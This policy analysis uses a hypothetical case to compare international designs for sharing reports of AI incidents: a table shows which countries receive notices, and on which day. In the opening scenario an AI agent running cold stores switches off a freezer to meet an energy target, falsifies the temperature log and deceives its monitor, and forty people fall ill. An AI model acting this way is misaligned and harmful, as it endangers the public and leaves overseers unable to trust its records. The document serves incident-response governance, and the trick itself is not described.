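Suppose a frozen-food company in Bergen lets an AI agent run its cold stores. In March 2027 the agent finds that it can meet its energy target by switching off a freezer at night and editing the temperature log. Forty people in Spain fall ill after eating the company's prawns. The agent's Canadian developer discovers the cause and finds that the agent used a trick to deceive the program that monitors it. The trick would probably work with other developers' models. Warehouses in Vietnam also use the agent.

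In this example, Norway, Canada and Britain are in the core group, Singapore is in a wider group, and Vietnam and China are in neither unless membership is universal. A "notice" gives the product, the version and the advice to check every freezer with a separate thermometer. The days are counted from Norway's first report and are guesses.

| Design | Britain | Singapore | Vietnam | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
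| Closed small group | Full report, including the trick, on day 2 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Universal exchange without tiers | Notice on day 2; Norway and Canada keep the trick back | The same | The same | The same |
| Universal network with tiers | Full report on day 2 | Notice and cause on day 2 | Notice on day 2 | Notice on day 2 |
| Core that publishes summaries | Full report on day 2 | Notice on day 5 | Notice on day 5 | Notice on day 5 |
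| Regional hubs | Full report on day 2 | Notice and cause on day 3, as host of the hub | Notice in Vietnamese on day 4, with a number to call | Notice only if a hub serves it |
| Groups that merge later | Full report on day 2 | Notice after the merger | Nothing until it joins | Nothing until it joins |

Vietnam needs little more than the notice. It could then have warehouse staff reading thermometers within hours. It would receive the notice under every design except the closed group and the separate groups before they merge. Britain does worse under the universal exchange than under any other design, because Norway and Canada would not describe the trick to 193 governments.

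Vietnam may also have useful information to send back. For example, its inspectors might find altered logs in two warehouses but not in a third, where the managers never set an energy target, which would be a clue about the cause. They could report this through a tiered network or a regional hub, but a core group that only publishes summaries would have to add an address for replies.

None of the designs gives Chinese developers the method, although their own agents may be vulnerable to it. Canada could still help them a little by adding a line to the notice that advises developers to test whether their agents alter the records that monitors rely on. Chinese laboratories would then know where to look. Attackers would learn something too, but far less than they would from the method itself.
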